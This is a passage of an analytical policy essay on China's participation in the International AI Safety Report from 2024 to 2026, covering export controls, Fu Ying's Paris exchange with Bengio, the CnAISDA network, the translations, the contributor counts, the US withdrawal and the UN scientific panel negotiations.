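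### Indirect effects

The controls could still have affected Chinese participation in other ways, for example by limiting computing power. There is good evidence that Chinese developers have less of it than American ones, and the UN Scientific Panel's figures on supercomputers fit this. It is harder to establish how much of the gap is due to the controls. Chinese companies have rented chips in South-East Asian data centres since 2022. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports also account for some of the shortage.

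There is almost no evidence that having fewer chips reduced Chinese participation in the Report. Zeng, Yao, Zhang and Ng did not need chips to read papers and comment on drafts. Over time, a shortage might reduce the number of Chinese experiments that the writers could cite. But R1 came out more than two years after the chip controls began and was prominent enough for Bengio to mention it in a late note.

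Institutional caution is a more plausible cause, but it is nearly impossible to measure. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), written the day after the listing took effect, predicted damage to business confidence and to cooperation abroad. The US government did want others to notice. Alan Estevez, then in charge of US export controls, said the changes to the list sent "a clear message" about the consequences of supporting China's military modernisation. A university lawyer who got that message might advise against working with a listed company even where the law allows it. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to consult the US list of controlled items, so a procedure for acting on such caution already exists.

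No institution seems to have said publicly that it declined to work on the Report, or left out a Chinese reviewer, because of the controls. This is only weak evidence that the controls had no such effects, because an invitation that is never sent leaves no public record. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the UK in 2017 as the most frequent partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that position. But they excluded incomplete data for 2023 and 2024, so their series ends too early to show whether the chip controls of October 2022 changed anything.

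Distrust between the two governments is the best documented of the three. In April 2025 China put 16 American organisations on its own export control list and barred sales to them of goods with both civilian and military uses. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing suspended those measures for another two months from 10 November 2026, at almost the same time as BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Each government now treats its lists as something it can bargain with. Chinese developers also fear that Washington will restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to Singh, which would extend the dispute to material that anyone can download.

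Scientific and diplomatic contact continued despite the distrust. By February 2024, sixteen months after Washington first restricted chip exports, China had taken up its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva that May, and in November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zeng still held China's seat on the panel in July 2025, six months after the Zhipu listing.

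## February to December 2025: how the report was received in Beijing

Bengio took the first full edition of the Report to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as President Xi's special representative. Concordia AI pointed out in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #19*, that he was much more senior than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. In his speech, Zhang promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese comments on the Report itself came from Fu Ying, a retired diplomat, at a side event on 10 February.

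### Fu Ying and Bengio in Paris

Fu is a former vice foreign minister and former ambassador to the UK. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. In Paris she spoke on a panel about the science of AI safety with Bengio and Alondra Nelson, one of the Report's senior advisers. The panel was part of a forum that the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank, ran alongside the summit.

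Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document and said that the Chinese translation came to about 400 pages and she had not finished it, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. The BBC took this as poking fun, which it probably was. But the Report had been out for only twelve days, so the fact that she hadn't finished it hardly suggests low regard.

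The two then disagreed about open-source AI, which outsiders can inspect and build on. Fu said that openness makes it easier to find and fix problems, and that the large companies' lack of transparency "makes people nervous". Bengio replied that criminals can misuse open systems, though he granted that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

Two Chinese accounts give a rather different impression of what Fu Ying said in Paris. Her centre published a record on 15 February, in Chinese as *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) and in English as *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Xinhua, the state news agency, covered her remarks in *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025).

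| Remark | BBC | Tsinghua CISS | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Report is very long and Fu had not finished it | Included | Left out | Left out |
| The Report attracted attention in China | Left out | Included | Left out |
| US–China tension is harming cooperation on AI | Included | Included | Included |
| American efforts to block Chinese technology have poisoned the atmosphere | Left out | Included | Included |
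| Open systems are preferable to secret ones | Included | Included | Included |
| Bengio's reply that open systems invite misuse | Included | Included | Left out |
| Chinese development is fast but "full of problems" | Included | Left out | Left out |

The BBC reported that Fu regretted the state of US–China relations but left out that she held Washington responsible for it, which was a large part of her message. In her centre's record, she treats geopolitical interference as a third kind of AI safety problem, alongside the risks of applying the technology and of developing it further. Zhao's South China Morning Post article, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, also led with Fu's appeal for cooperation between the two countries and her doubts that it would happen.

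The Tsinghua record has no jokes about length, although the Chinese version calls the discussion serious but not without humour. The record does include some praise. The English version says the Report "received much attention in China", while the Chinese original says only that it "received attention". Fu also quoted a line from the Report that she called thought-provoking, which says that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path people take. The line comes from the list of key findings at the front and is among the least contentious in the document, so quoting it reveals little about how far she had read or how much she agreed with.

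Her centre compiled the record from her speeches and conversations throughout the summit, including a closed-door dinner, so she may have praised the Report somewhere other than the panel. The BBC and Tsinghua accounts do not contradict each other, and she could easily have meant both the joke and the compliment.

Xinhua's story mentioned neither Bengio nor the Report, which seems more informative about the Report's credibility in Beijing. This is only limited evidence, because the story was a short news item about a former diplomat's views, but an editor who considered the Report a useful authority could easily have named it.

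### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Fu also teased Bengio about the name "AI Safety Institute", saying that China already had plenty of institutes and had chosen a name that stressed collaboration. She was referring to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which made its public debut at another side event in Paris that week. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. The UK and the US had announced the first ones at Bletchley, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had launched one or something like it.

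CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations. Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories, namely the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks with ties to the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development

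Singer and colleagues, whose Carnegie study is the fullest account of CnAISDA, were surprised that the last of these was a member, because it has little connection to AI and works mostly on industrial development. They suggest it may be there to balance the members whose main interest is safety.

By their account, CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign counterparts, and it also advises the Chinese government. Several of its members test AI models, but the association does not. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, had started with about £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was in English only. The author of the newsletter Geopolitechs, who attended several side events in Paris, called the association a loose network without a secretariat and took its form as a sign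 that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to approach the subject.

The association's English name puts "safety" first, while its Chinese name puts "development" first. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, from Stanford University, adds that the Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security. Foreign and Chinese readers may therefore have different ideas of what the association is for.

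It is less clear whether CnAISDA speaks for the Chinese government. Fu wrote that China had set it up "with government support". Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not determine which part of the government had given its support. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency. Concordia AI noted in its newsletter that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association, although state media covered the launch widely. Zhang was in Paris at the time and could have endorsed it.

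Three of the four mainland contributors to the January 2025 edition of the Report work for founding members of the association. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang work at Tsinghua, and Zeng works at the Institute of Automation. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads, is also a founding member. The fourth contributor, Ng, works at Concordia AI, which is not a founding member. Yao gave the keynote speech at the association's launch, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

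The Report was one of several international projects that drew in the same people, so the overlap does not show that it produced CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese scientists' interest in catastrophic AI risk to the late 2010s, and they think the new British and American institutes made some of them want a Chinese one. Zeng had announced his own "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and for months several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the national body. Singer later contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so any bias in the study is probably towards giving such projects too much credit.

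At the launch, CnAISDA presented an initiative with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reproduce. It calls for the UN to be the central platform for consultation on AI governance, with the world's safety institutes in a supporting role. It also calls for scientific consensus on risks and "red lines", warning thresholds for potentially catastrophic systems, and "expert panels for global AI risk identification and assessment". The initiative does not mention the Report, although the Report was already an expert assessment of AI risks and Yao had been advising on it for about a year. The initiative's Chinese version refers to an expert group for identifying risks and for testing and evaluation, so the drafters may have wanted something more practical than a literature review. Even so, the proposal seems odd coming from people who already belonged to such a panel, unless they thought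 the existing one was the wrong place for this work.

American partners were unlikely in any case, because the US government has put one of the association's founding members, the Beijing Academy of AI, on the Entity List. Singer and colleagues thought the association would find it easier to work with others, such as Singapore, which had already tested models with the academy.

### Two Chinese translations

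The 400-page translation that Fu mentioned cannot have been the official one, because the UK government only added a Chinese version to its website on 18 February, eight days after the panel. It added Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish versions at the same time. Together with English, these cover the six official languages of the UN, so the Chinese version was part of a standard set rather than a special approach to Beijing.

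The official text is also far too short. *国际人工智能安全报告* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) contains only the list of contributors, the Chair's note on o3 and R1, the key findings and the executive summary, in just over 20 pages. It omits the chapters, with most of the evidence and the references. A Chinese official who relied on this version could read the Report's conclusions but could not check the reasons for them.

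The summary does cover open-weight models, on which Fu and Bengio had disagreed, and it includes points from both sides. These models are more transparent, and researchers can find their flaws more easily, but a developer cannot recall them or make sure that every copy receives a safety update. The summary also notes broad agreement that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose. Fu's case for openness is therefore compatible with the Report.

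The UK does not seem to have put much effort into the translation. One sentence about new research on bias and loss of control appears twice in a row in slightly different words, and the entry for France contains a traditional character in otherwise simplified text. The list of contributors gives Zeng and Ng their Chinese names, but Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang appear only in Latin letters. Most Chinese readers know Yao as 姚期智, and searching the official text for that name would not have found him. If the UK hoped that eminent Chinese scientists would recommend the Report to Chinese readers, printing their names this way made that less likely.

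Nobody seems to have publicly taken credit for the full translation. One small hint that CISS was not working from the British text is its Chinese record of Fu's remarks, published three days before the British version went online. The record words the line she praised differently, with decisions determining where "humanity" is heading instead of which path "we" will take, though this could be Fu's own paraphrase.

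The unidentified translator took less than two weeks, unless he or she had an advance copy. The quick translation is decent evidence that somebody in or near Chinese policy circles wanted to read the whole Report, but it doesn't show much about whether an institution backed the work, since software can now translate a document of that length in minutes.

### Citation and resemblance in Chinese policy

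In 2025 Chinese institutions issued two documents where one might expect to see the Report's influence, though they carry very different weight as evidence. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, is meant for developers of the most advanced models. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared in September.

Concordia AI's Ng helped write the Report, and Shanghai AI Laboratory is a founding member of CnAISDA. If their framework cites the Report or sorts risks in a similar way, this would confirm that people close to the Report know it and find it useful. It could also help the Report's ideas reach Chinese developers, but it would not show that anyone further from the Report had accepted them.

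The AI Safety Governance Framework is a better test because it comes from the official standards system. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued version 1.0 in September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a translation from a European standardisation project in China, the committee wrote the framework to implement China's own Global AI Governance Initiative.

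It is uncertain how much the drafters of version 2.0 took from the Report, if anything, and shared risk categories cannot settle the matter. Loss of control, for example, is prominent in the Report and unusual in older technology regulation. But Concordia AI reported that a researcher at a government cybersecurity centre had already drawn attention to provisions on loss of human control in version 1.0, which came out four months before the first full edition of the Report. The drafters of version 1.0 could have borrowed from the interim report, which was available by then, but China's 2021 ethical norms already called for human control, so they could also have had the idea without it.

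Timing also makes it hard to trace other official documents to the Report. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards in January 2025, with future standards on loss of control, but the Report came out only at the end of that month. In April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI. Its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The Report also discusses early warning systems, but Chinese leaders were already moving in this direction. The party had set itself the goal of a system for supervising AI safety in July 2024, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had described unrestrained competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected danger, eight days before the Report was published.

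Chinese institutions name foreign sources when they find them useful. When CAICT asked companies that had signed a set of Chinese safety commitments to share how they were carrying them out, it referred to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory in Beijing, quoted a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in a commentary on version 1.0. So a general reluctance to cite foreign sources would not explain an absence of citations to the Report.

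Weak evidence suggests that Chinese documents did not rely on the Report. For a June 2025 study of CnAISDA, Singer and colleagues surveyed hundreds of Chinese media articles and party documents. They discuss the Report as a project that Chinese scientists joined, and they name no Chinese document that relies on it. They were not looking for citations, so they could have missed some.

CAICT's work on safety draws mainly on domestic research. The preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a study of AI safety governance in 2025, presents the work as building on white papers and frameworks that CAICT had published since 2021. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT also compared Chinese and foreign safety tests and found that their methods overlap but their subjects differ. Foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests look more at whether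 a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. The Report offers little help in designing such compliance tests, which may partly explain its limited use.

### Experts and officials

There is little evidence that Chinese officials accepted the Report's findings in 2025. China kept its nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, which shows that it accepted the process, but no serving minister or ministry seems to have endorsed a finding. Some policy documents resemble the Report, but the resemblances have other explanations. Experts did more with the Report. Fu discussed it in public, somebody translated it, and some independent use followed soon after the end of the year. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), a commentary from Fudan University, compares the new edition with the 2025 one to assess whether the world had become safer. Neither Liu nor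 Yuan has a known role in the Report.

This could be read as a partial success for Chinese participation. The scientists who worked on the Report were also among those who built CnAISDA, which gave foreign safety institutes somebody to talk to in China. Fu, who is closer to the foreign policy establishment than Yao or Zhang, told a Chinese audience that the Report had attracted attention. Xue Lan, who introduced CnAISDA in Paris, advises the State Council. On this view, the Report had the attention of people who advise the government, and official use might follow later. But these people had been meeting Western scientists before the Report existed, and they might have read it just as closely if no Chinese scientist had worked on it.

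Officials may also have kept their distance deliberately, because the UK ran the project. The British AI Safety Institute, which housed the secretariat, belonged to an international network of safety institutes that the United States had led and China had not joined. Geopolitechs described that network as an attempt to set common testing rules within the West, and reported that members of the Chinese delegation in Paris believed Washington had long tried to shut China out of AI governance. An official who shared that belief would have had good reason to let professors take part in the Report but keep ministries out.

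Beijing also promoted its own international forums. Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported. Later in the year, Xi and a vice foreign minister promoted a Chinese proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Even Zeng, China's nominee, worked on a different international report. He co-led the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme, which published its findings at the conference's Wuzhen summit in November, according to China Daily (2025). His co-lead was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, so Zeng was still working with foreigners, but through a Chinese forum.

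It is difficult to tell whether Chinese officials were deliberately keeping their distance from the Report or were indifferent to it, because either would explain their silence. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025 the leadership's priority was to spread AI through the economy, and officials may have had little use for a long report on the technology's risks. Evidence that a ministry discouraged use of the Report would suggest they were keeping their distance, but there does not seem to be any.

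Both readings could be right, since experts can welcome a document that officials ignore. There is less support for the claim that experts paid attention to the Report because of Chinese participation. Foreign media emphasized China's involvement. On the day of publication, AP's *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* (2025) reported that 30 countries, including the US and China, backed the Report, and called this rare cooperation. Fu could have made the same point more forcefully to Chinese readers, because Yao and Zhang work at her university. But in the record her centre published, she described the Report as Bengio's and mentioned none of its Chinese contributors.

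## October 2025 to February 2026: the second report, with China and without the United States

The second full edition of the Report came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. China kept its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel, and four people from mainland institutions took part, as in both earlier editions. The United States had nominated someone for each of those editions but was absent from this one.

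### Three editions compared

The table counts people by the employer given beside their names in the contributor lists of Bengio's interim report, the UK government's January 2025 edition and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. Each percentage is a share of the number of experts stated in that edition.

| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in total | 75 | 96 | over 100 |
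| Chinese government's nominee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Senior advisers, mainland China | 2 of 26 | 2 of 32 | 2 of 24 |
| Senior advisers, Hong Kong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writers, mainland China | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writers, Hong Kong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All mainland contributors | 4 (5.3%) | 4 (4.2%) | 4 (under 4%) |
| Mainland and Hong Kong together | 6 (8.0%) | 5 (5.2%) | 4 (under 4%) |
| Company reviewers, mainland China | no companies took part | 1 of 14 | 0 of 18 |
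| Civil society reviewers, mainland China | 0 (UK organisations only) | 0 of 19 | 0 of 30 |

The number of mainland contributors stayed the same while the project grew, so their share fell slightly. The 2026 share is the least certain because the Chair, panel members, writers and advisers in that edition total only 92, and the team presumably reached "over 100" by counting some outside reviewers. Measured against the 92, the mainland share is 4.3%, almost the same as in January 2025. The acknowledgements also name about 70 informal reviewers without giving their employers, so the list doesn't show whether any of them work in China.

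Hong Kong was no longer represented, because the January 2025 edition had already stopped listing Fung under her old university and Khalatbari was not in the 2026 writing group.

China had four contributors, more than most countries. Brazil and Chile, for example, each had a nominee and one senior adviser. The United States had many more, though it had no nominee. Nine of the 33 writers and seven of the 24 senior advisers in 2026 worked at American universities.

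The same Chinese contributors returned for the second report. Yao and Zhang remained senior advisers, although that group shrank by a quarter between the two full editions. Ng was one of only four people who wrote for all three editions. Zeng probably still held China's seat on the panel. The 2026 edition lists the countries without naming their nominees, but Zeng was on the UK government's list of July 2025 and there is no sign that Beijing replaced him afterwards.

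However, none of the four gained a more central role in the drafting. The 2026 team had two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers, and Ng belonged to the larger writing group below them. Those nine had also worked on both 2025 Key Updates. Nobody from a Chinese institution was a writer on either Update, though Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to both.

### The missing American seat

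By July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, had replaced Saif Khan as the American representative on the panel. Both Key Updates describe a panel of 30 countries, the same number as before. But according to the Chair's web page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 29 nations nominated a representative, along with the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States therefore seems to have left between November 2025 and February 2026, although the team may have reused an old description of the panel in the Updates.

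Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had declined to back the new edition. He said the US government had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and no American official seems to have explained the decision publicly.

"Sign" is a slightly odd word here, because the Report's procedure has no signing step. Presumably the US government asked the team to leave the country's name off. If so, American comments may have shaped a text that the US government does not support, and the 29 countries still on the list have not formally approved it either.

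Bengio did not know, or did not say, why Washington declined. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **General policy.** Axios (2025) recalled Vice President JD Vance's statement at the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and it voted against the UN Scientific Panel the month after.
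- **An objection to the content.** American officials had read drafts, so they knew what they were declining. But an objection to particular passages would not have required the government to withdraw its name, if the option of a recorded dissent still applied.

General policy seems more likely, but it does not explain the timing. Vance spoke in February 2025, and the Commerce Department still had a nominee on the panel five months later. In September 2025, Axios reported that, according to the organisers of one series of AI safety events, Americans had attended, though there was "not necessarily always government presence". Axios expected Washington's approach to the New Delhi summit to show its intentions. The American position may have hardened during the year, or nobody senior may have considered the Report until the final version needed a decision.

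The Report's team did not draw attention to the change. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) referred to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". This is accurate, since there were 29 countries and three organisations, but earlier editions had given the number of countries separately, and readers would not notice from the combined figure that a country was missing. Bengio was open about it when asked, and said that a wider consensus would have been better.

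It is hard to say whether the American absence made the Report more or less useful to China. Chinese officials who thought of it as a Western project had slightly less reason to do so once the United States had left. But a shared scientific picture is most valuable to China if the American government shares it, which it no longer did. Both effects were probably small, because Chinese ministries had made little visible use of the Report in 2025, when both governments backed it, and the British government still provided part of the secretariat, alongside Mila, a Canadian research institute.

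### No Chinese company among the reviewers

The American government was absent in 2026, but the American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and Microsoft again reviewed the draft, and OpenAI did so for the first time. China had a government nominee, but no Chinese company reviewed the draft.

The absence of Chinese companies has no documented cause. Zhipu, which reviewed the January 2025 edition and was added to the US Entity List that month, did not review the next one. The listing did not forbid such a review, but it could have made the secretariat or the company more cautious. Zhipu may also have declined for commercial reasons, missed a deadline, or never been invited.

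The Entity List may not explain Zhipu's absence, because two companies that were not on it also stopped reviewing. Of the 14 companies that reviewed the January 2025 edition, 11 returned. The three that did not were Zhipu, the South African company Lelapa AI and the American image library Shutterstock. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company among the reviewers, so its departure left none. Alibaba and Tencent, which had both gone to Bletchley, reviewed neither full edition, so most of the gap in Chinese participation existed before Zhipu was listed.

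The secretariat did find new reviewers outside the United States and Europe, including LG AI Research and Naver from South Korea. The list grew to 18 companies, none of them Chinese. That absence probably mattered most for the passages on company safety practices and open-weight models. OpenAI or Meta could point out a mistake in how the report described its policies, but a Chinese developer had to rely on Zeng, Ng or the two Tsinghua professors to notice one. Zhang's years at Baidu would have helped him spot such mistakes, but he had no duty to speak for Chinese industry.

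### Chinese AI in the text

The body of the first Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, names no Chinese model, company or policy, though it discusses systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by name. The Update is mainly about "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek's R1 was an early and well-known example, and Bengio had singled it out in his note to the January edition. The omission may be due to the Update's focus on the most capable models and on precautions that those three companies had announced.

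The writers also avoided naming states when describing hostile uses of AI. They reported that "state-linked and criminal groups" were using AI for hacking, and the 2026 edition's list of key developments refers to "state-associated groups". In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published for the launch, Bengio pointed to the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in cyberattacks in late 2025. The article attributed the attacks to an alleged Chinese state-sponsored group. Leaving out the names of states probably makes a text easier for 29 governments to accept, though the team has not given that as a reason.

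The second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management, has more on China. In it, the UK government named China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as one of three examples of new frameworks for general-purpose AI, alongside the EU's code of practice and a reporting scheme that the G7 and the OECD run for AI developers. The update described all three as emphasising transparency requirements, model evaluations and incident reporting, and said it was too early to judge whether such frameworks would work.

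The Report presents the framework, an official Chinese document, fairly favourably by citing it as evidence on the same footing as Western documents. A citation of the Report by the committee behind the framework would show that the Report has credibility in Beijing, but none is known so far.

The second International AI Safety Report counts at least 12 companies that had published or announced a "Frontier AI Safety Framework", a policy on how a developer will test and control its most capable models. None of the 12 companies it names is Chinese, though the list does include Naver from South Korea, Cohere from Canada and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

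Part of the explanation is what the second Key Update counted. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had published a framework for frontier developers earlier in 2025, but neither is a company describing its own commercial models. Chinese companies had also signed a set of domestic safety commitments, which are less detailed than the frameworks on the list. The second Key Update therefore does not show that Chinese developers lacked safety policies, and a Chinese company reviewing the draft might have asked for a sentence making this clear. The 2026 edition repeated the number 12 in its list of key developments without mentioning the Chinese framework or commitments.

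The second Update does not name Chinese companies, but its discussion of open-weight models is the part most relevant to them. It reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap had shortened. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek tend to release their weights, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs private, so this gap overlaps with the one between the two countries. It is a poor measure of the gap between the countries, however, because some American companies release weights too. The 2026 edition's opening list of seven key developments does not mention the relative positions of the United States and China.

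The report's evidence on open weights partly supports Fu Ying and partly supports Bengio in their Paris argument. The report credits open models with benefits for research, access and transparency. It also says that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but researchers had reversed this by retraining models on fewer than 100 examples. Removing harmful material from the training data seemed harder to reverse. A Chinese developer that wants to keep releasing weights would find this result useful even if it didn't share Bengio's wider worries.

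The January 2025 edition put its section on open-weight models in the chapter on risks. The 2026 edition puts it in the chapter on risk management, between the sections on technical safeguards and society's resilience to harm. The move suggests that the team had come to see openness mainly as something to manage, which is closer to the Chinese view, but a change in the table of contents is weak evidence.

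Neither Key Update discusses research published in Chinese, though their sources include work in English by Chinese experts. The second Update cites the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety co-written by Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, among others. The first Update acknowledges a related weakness, that most evaluations of AI models are only in English, so researchers may overestimate how well models perform in other languages.

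### What "emerging risks" left out

Bengio wrote in his foreword that the team had narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks after "extensive consultation". The January 2025 edition had sections on the global divide in AI research and development and on market concentration. The 2026 contents pages list no counterpart to either, and the edition's footnote on dropped subjects does not mention them.

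These two were the closest to what Beijing says it wants from international work on AI. Chinese delegates had called for narrowing the gap between countries as early as the Bletchley summit. But Beijing may have lost less than this suggests, because the 2025 section on the divide listed China among the suppliers that poorer countries depend on.

The second report dropped the section on who can afford to build and study AI, but it still covered who uses it. Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Only the dropped subject involves chips and computing power, which Chinese complaints about American policy would concern.

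The narrower scope suited the Chinese contributors better than it suited their government. Zeng, Yao and Zhang had all warned publicly of catastrophic risks, and the section on loss of control remained. The sections on AI-generated content and on influence and manipulation also overlap with Chinese regulators' long-standing concern about what people see online. However, the Report treats these as problems of fraud and deception, while Chinese rules also cover political content.

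The panel advises on scope, and Zeng was a member at the end of the planning phase, which ran from February to July 2025. He could therefore have argued for a broader scope, but whether he did is unknown. The American nominee was also still on the panel then, so the team probably settled on the narrower scope before it knew that the United States would drop out.

The strongest statement about access in the 2026 edition is in a foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, who tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and called for "fair access to compute and data" and responsible openness of models. A Chinese minister could have written much the same. Ministers from the UK and from the country hosting the next summit (South Korea, France, then India) have written the forewords to all three editions. China has not hosted a summit in the series, so its ministers have not had this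 opportunity to endorse the Report.

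## 2023 to March 2026: the UN panel is created and two Chinese scientists join it

Chinese ministers can make their views on AI known at the UN without a summit invitation, and China has a vote there. China took part in the talks that set up the UN Scientific Panel, mostly as part of a bloc of developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to have much more say over the scientists than governments got.

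### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

Secretary-General António Guterres announced the High-level Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). On 18 October, President Xi had launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported discussion of a new international institution for AI under the UN. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, two Fudan University scholars, treat the initiative as the start of China's campaign for a UN-centred system in their article on the UN's role in governing AI, *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* (2026).

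The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries. Some were officials, such as the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and others came from companies and universities. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists two people from Chinese institutions, both professors:

- **Yi Zeng**, China's nominee to the Report's Expert Advisory Panel. His laboratory's page, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, also lists him in expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization.
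- **Zhang Linghan**, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. A week after Bletchley she gave an interview to a Chinese state-run newspaper, published as Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), and described the Bletchley Declaration as envisioning a global mechanism for governing AI.

The Advisory Body's final report, which recommended the scientific panel, came out on 19 September 2024. Three days later, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in which they decided to create both the panel and the Global Dialogue. Delegations must have settled most of the Compact before they saw the final report, so the interim report probably influenced the Compact more. It is not known what Zeng or Zhang Linghan contributed to the recommendation.

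### Who would choose the scientists

The Compact left the panel's size, membership and rules to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led from January 2025.

On 19 February Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries with which China aligns itself. G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) asked for a structure like that of the IPCC, with four levels:

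- a plenary made up of government representatives
- a bureau elected by member states, with a fair share of places for each region
- an executive or steering committee
- working groups of independent scientists, chosen by a process of nomination and review like the IPCC's

Nine days later Costa Rica and Spain circulated a different model in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel would consist only of independent experts, and a selection committee would oversee open nominations. Iraq replied for the bloc on 14 March, in another G77 statement (2025), that the bloc "strongly rejects" the committee. It saw no need for one because member states would elect the bureau themselves. It argued that the panel had to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, and that this required defined roles for both governments and scientists.

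The bloc has a reasonable case. Governments that help run an assessment have more reason to use it, and a country with few internationally known AI researchers may put more trust in an election it can vote in than in a competition run from UN headquarters. But a government that helps elect the leadership can also try to keep out people whose findings it expects to dislike. Government involvement would probably also slow the work, as it has in the IPCC.

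Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, wrote in his Council on Foreign Relations article that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. He described the bloc as asking for a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and for more involvement in nominating experts. This understates the bloc's first request, which was for a plenary of governments, though the bloc may have settled for less as the talks went on.

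The two sides agreed more easily about other sources of pressure. According to Oweke, nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. Governments also wanted to protect it from UN agencies, which compete for mandates and funding, so they refused to let the UN's digital office provide all of the panel's support staff.

Governments' role in choosing the experts changed with almost every draft. The table draws on the UN's own texts and, for March and May, on summaries by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy. The summaries are *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

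| Text (2025) | Who picks the experts | Part for governments | Limit on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | None specified | None |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts | General Assembly elects 40 advisers | None reported |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A 20-person appointment committee | States nominate and elect half the committee; a plenary of states meets twice a year | None reported |
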